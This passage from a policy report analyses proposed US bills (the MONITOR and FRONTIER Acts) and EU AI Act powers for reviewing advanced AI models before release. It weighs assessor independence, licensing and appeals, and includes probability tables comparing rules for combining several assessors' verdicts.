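Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would create a full licensing system, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. Without a decision from officials, the model could not be released, whereas a power to block would allow its release unless they intervened in time.

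Licensing would therefore prevent some false approvals that come from delay or neglect, but cause more false refusals when the regulator is short of staff. Its results would also depend heavily on the verification organizations. If developers chose and paid them, as factories chose and paid their auditors under Gujarat's old pollution audit system, some reports would probably be too lenient, though a regulator that read them critically could catch some of these.

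#### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the first version in July, with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, among its cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says its aims include uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. In November, Trahan released a revised version that lets states go further. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revision also adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

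The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026) sorts developers by size. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations.

| Developer | Over the previous three years | Main outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Assessment by a licensed verification organization |

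The yearly audit is fairly weak, because a developer with a lenient framework could pass just by following it. The developer hires the auditor and may pay it, though neither can have a financial interest in the other. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, notes that this auditor doesn't need to be licensed as a verification organization. Only the very large developers would have outsiders judge whether their safety practices are good enough.

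The size limits leave out some potentially dangerous companies. A laboratory that spent $20 billion on AI but earned $1 billion would not count as very large. The regulator could raise the limits but not lower them, so if dangerous models became cheaper to build, Congress would have to change the law for the assessments to cover their developers.

For the largest developers, the July text sets a test similar to the comparisons earlier in this report. Safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. The risk must be of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The text gives no figure for how likely such an event is, so two honest assessors could still disagree about whether a model passes.

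To become a verification organization, a company would have to submit a plan of its tests and methods and show that it is independent of the AI industry. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would approve the plan and could revoke the licence. Different organizations could use different methods, so they might miss different problems. But this would also make it easier for a developer to find the most lenient organization, unless the rules prevented developers from choosing.

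An organization could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make. This rule gives assessors a strong reason to look for faults, much as the back-checks in Gujarat did. It also gives them a reason to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves, which could hide the serious ones.

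Under the bill, releasing the weights of an existing model can count as a substantial change that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk, so a verdict on a hosted model would not automatically cover the open version. This provision is one of the bill's best features, since nobody can recall weights once they are released.

The July version also gives the Commerce Secretary emergency power to suspend the development or deployment of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. This leaves much of the power in the Commerce Department. The Under Secretary, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints, would write the rules, receive incident reports and license the assessors, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

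As a partial safeguard, an earlier draft let state attorneys general receive confidential reports and share in enforcement. *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) argues that with several enforcers, the federal government would not be "a single point of failure". The July text also lets state attorneys general opt in to receive reports. These reports would help if a federal official ignored an unfavorable assessment, but not if every assessor had missed the danger.

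#### Payment, appeals and the chance of passing

How assessors are paid matters most under the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, because both rely on private assessors. The FRONTIER Act's July text would require assessors to report their funding sources, which would expose some conflicts of interest. Paying assessors through a levy on all developers, and having an official assign them, would remove the main conflict.

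A company can usually challenge a federal agency's final decision in court, unless Congress provides otherwise. Judges mainly ask whether the agency followed the law and gave adequate reasons, and they rarely retest the product. A court could therefore correct a careless or politically motivated refusal, but it would be a poor judge of whether a model is dangerous. The public would also have trouble challenging a mistaken approval, because people harmed by a later disaster may not know beforehand that they have reason to object.

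Senate negotiators have discussed a different bill that would let the government block unsafe models and let companies appeal to a federal court. They mainly disagreed over who would run the tests, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Senator Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, wants to require developers to work with government experts. Unlike the three December bills, the draft bill would override state AI laws.

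OpenAI and Anthropic want different things. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act's outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judges the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it could make blocking a dangerous model harder than it is now. Stigler's account of regulatory capture suggests paying close attention to who chooses the assessors in any bill that developers favour, though their support doesn't make a bill bad.

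None of the three bills is close to becoming law. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Bills expire when a Congress ends, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any that haven't passed by early January 2027. Democrats will then control Congress, but they would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

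### What the European Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the kind of legal power that the American bills would create. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model, either directly or through independent experts it appoints. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge these decisions in the EU's courts.

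Developers of the most capable models have to notify the European Commission, test the models themselves and reduce serious risks, but they don't need its approval before release. The Commission has published rules for stopping a model, though it will usually act after release. The US government often sees a model before then but has no published rule for stopping it.

Acting after release may be good enough for a hosted model, because the developer can cut off European users within hours, but a withdrawal order could not retrieve copies of open weights that people have already downloaded. The EU AI Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it gives the Commission less control over internal use than the SAFE AI Act would give the US government.

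The Commission's main advantage as a second reviewer is that no American president can replace its staff or cut its budget. Its officials face political pressure too, including from European governments that want their countries to catch up in AI. But that pressure is different from Washington's, so the same political interest is less likely to capture both reviewers.

### One dangerous model and five assessors

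Suppose a new model is dangerous, but only one of five qualified assessors would notice, and nobody knows in advance which one. The next table shows how often different rules would block the model, and how many safe models they would block if each assessor independently refuses 20% of safe ones.

| Rule | Dangerous model stopped | Safe models refused |
|---|---|---|
| One assessor, chosen at random | 20% | 20% |
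| The developer can keep trying until one approves | 0% | 0.03% |
| Two chosen at random, and both must approve | 40% | 36% |
| Three of five must approve | 0% | 5.8% |
| All five must approve | 100% | 67% |

A majority vote is useless here because the others always outvote the one assessor who is right. Majorities did well in the earlier examples because most reviewers could recognise most dangers, but most reviewers may not recognise a new kind of danger.

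Under the executive order, the NSA is the only assessor. If the danger is hacking and the NSA is no better than the others, it has a 20% chance of noticing. Even if it did, the developer could still release the model unless the government used export controls or persuaded the developer to wait. If the danger is biological, the classified tests would miss it, although CAISI might find it under its separate agreements.

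The SAFE AI Act would also depend mainly on one team, which would test the model once before internal use and again before release. If the two tests were independent, the chance of noticing a problem would rise from 20% to 36%. But because the same people would be using similar tests, it would probably stay much closer to 20%. Stopping the model would also require the Commerce Secretary to act on the team's warning. If the Secretary did so nine times in ten, a 20% chance of noticing a problem would mean an 18% chance of stopping the model.

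Under the MONITOR Act, the result depends on how a developer gets its assessor. Random assignment by an official would stop the model 20% of the time. If the developer could try another assessor after a refusal, the model would always get through, because at least four of the five would approve it. Requiring the developer to disclose the first refusal would help only if the government took that refusal seriously despite a later approval.

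The FRONTIER Act has the same problem, and it also lets developers release without approval. Even if the developer hired the one assessor who noticed the danger, and that assessor reported it and recommended a fix, the government would have to intervene to stop the release. An official might hesitate to declare an emergency if the developer could produce four experts who disagreed. The other assessors could lose their licences after a disaster, which would make the next review more careful but would not prevent the disaster itself.

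If the European Commission chose an expert at random, it would again have a 20% chance of appointing the right one. It would probably make the appointment after release, when users might already have revealed the danger. The Federation's proposal would also give a 20% chance with one research centre, and a 40% chance with two, provided that the deciding agency refused any model that either centre failed.

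A panel could do better by responding to a single objection with more tests instead of an automatic refusal. Suppose all five assessors examine every model, and any objection leads to a joint review that confirms 90% of real dangers and dismisses 90% of false alarms. This would stop a dangerous model 90% of the time and refuse only about 7% of safe ones. However, the joint review would delay about two-thirds of safe models.

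The choice of assessors matters because each may notice dangers that the others would miss. If recognising a danger takes secret knowledge of military networks, the NSA may be the only assessor that can do it, and a panel of private firms would add nothing. If it takes experience with viruses, perhaps only a biosecurity group can do it, but the executive order gives no such group a place in the review.
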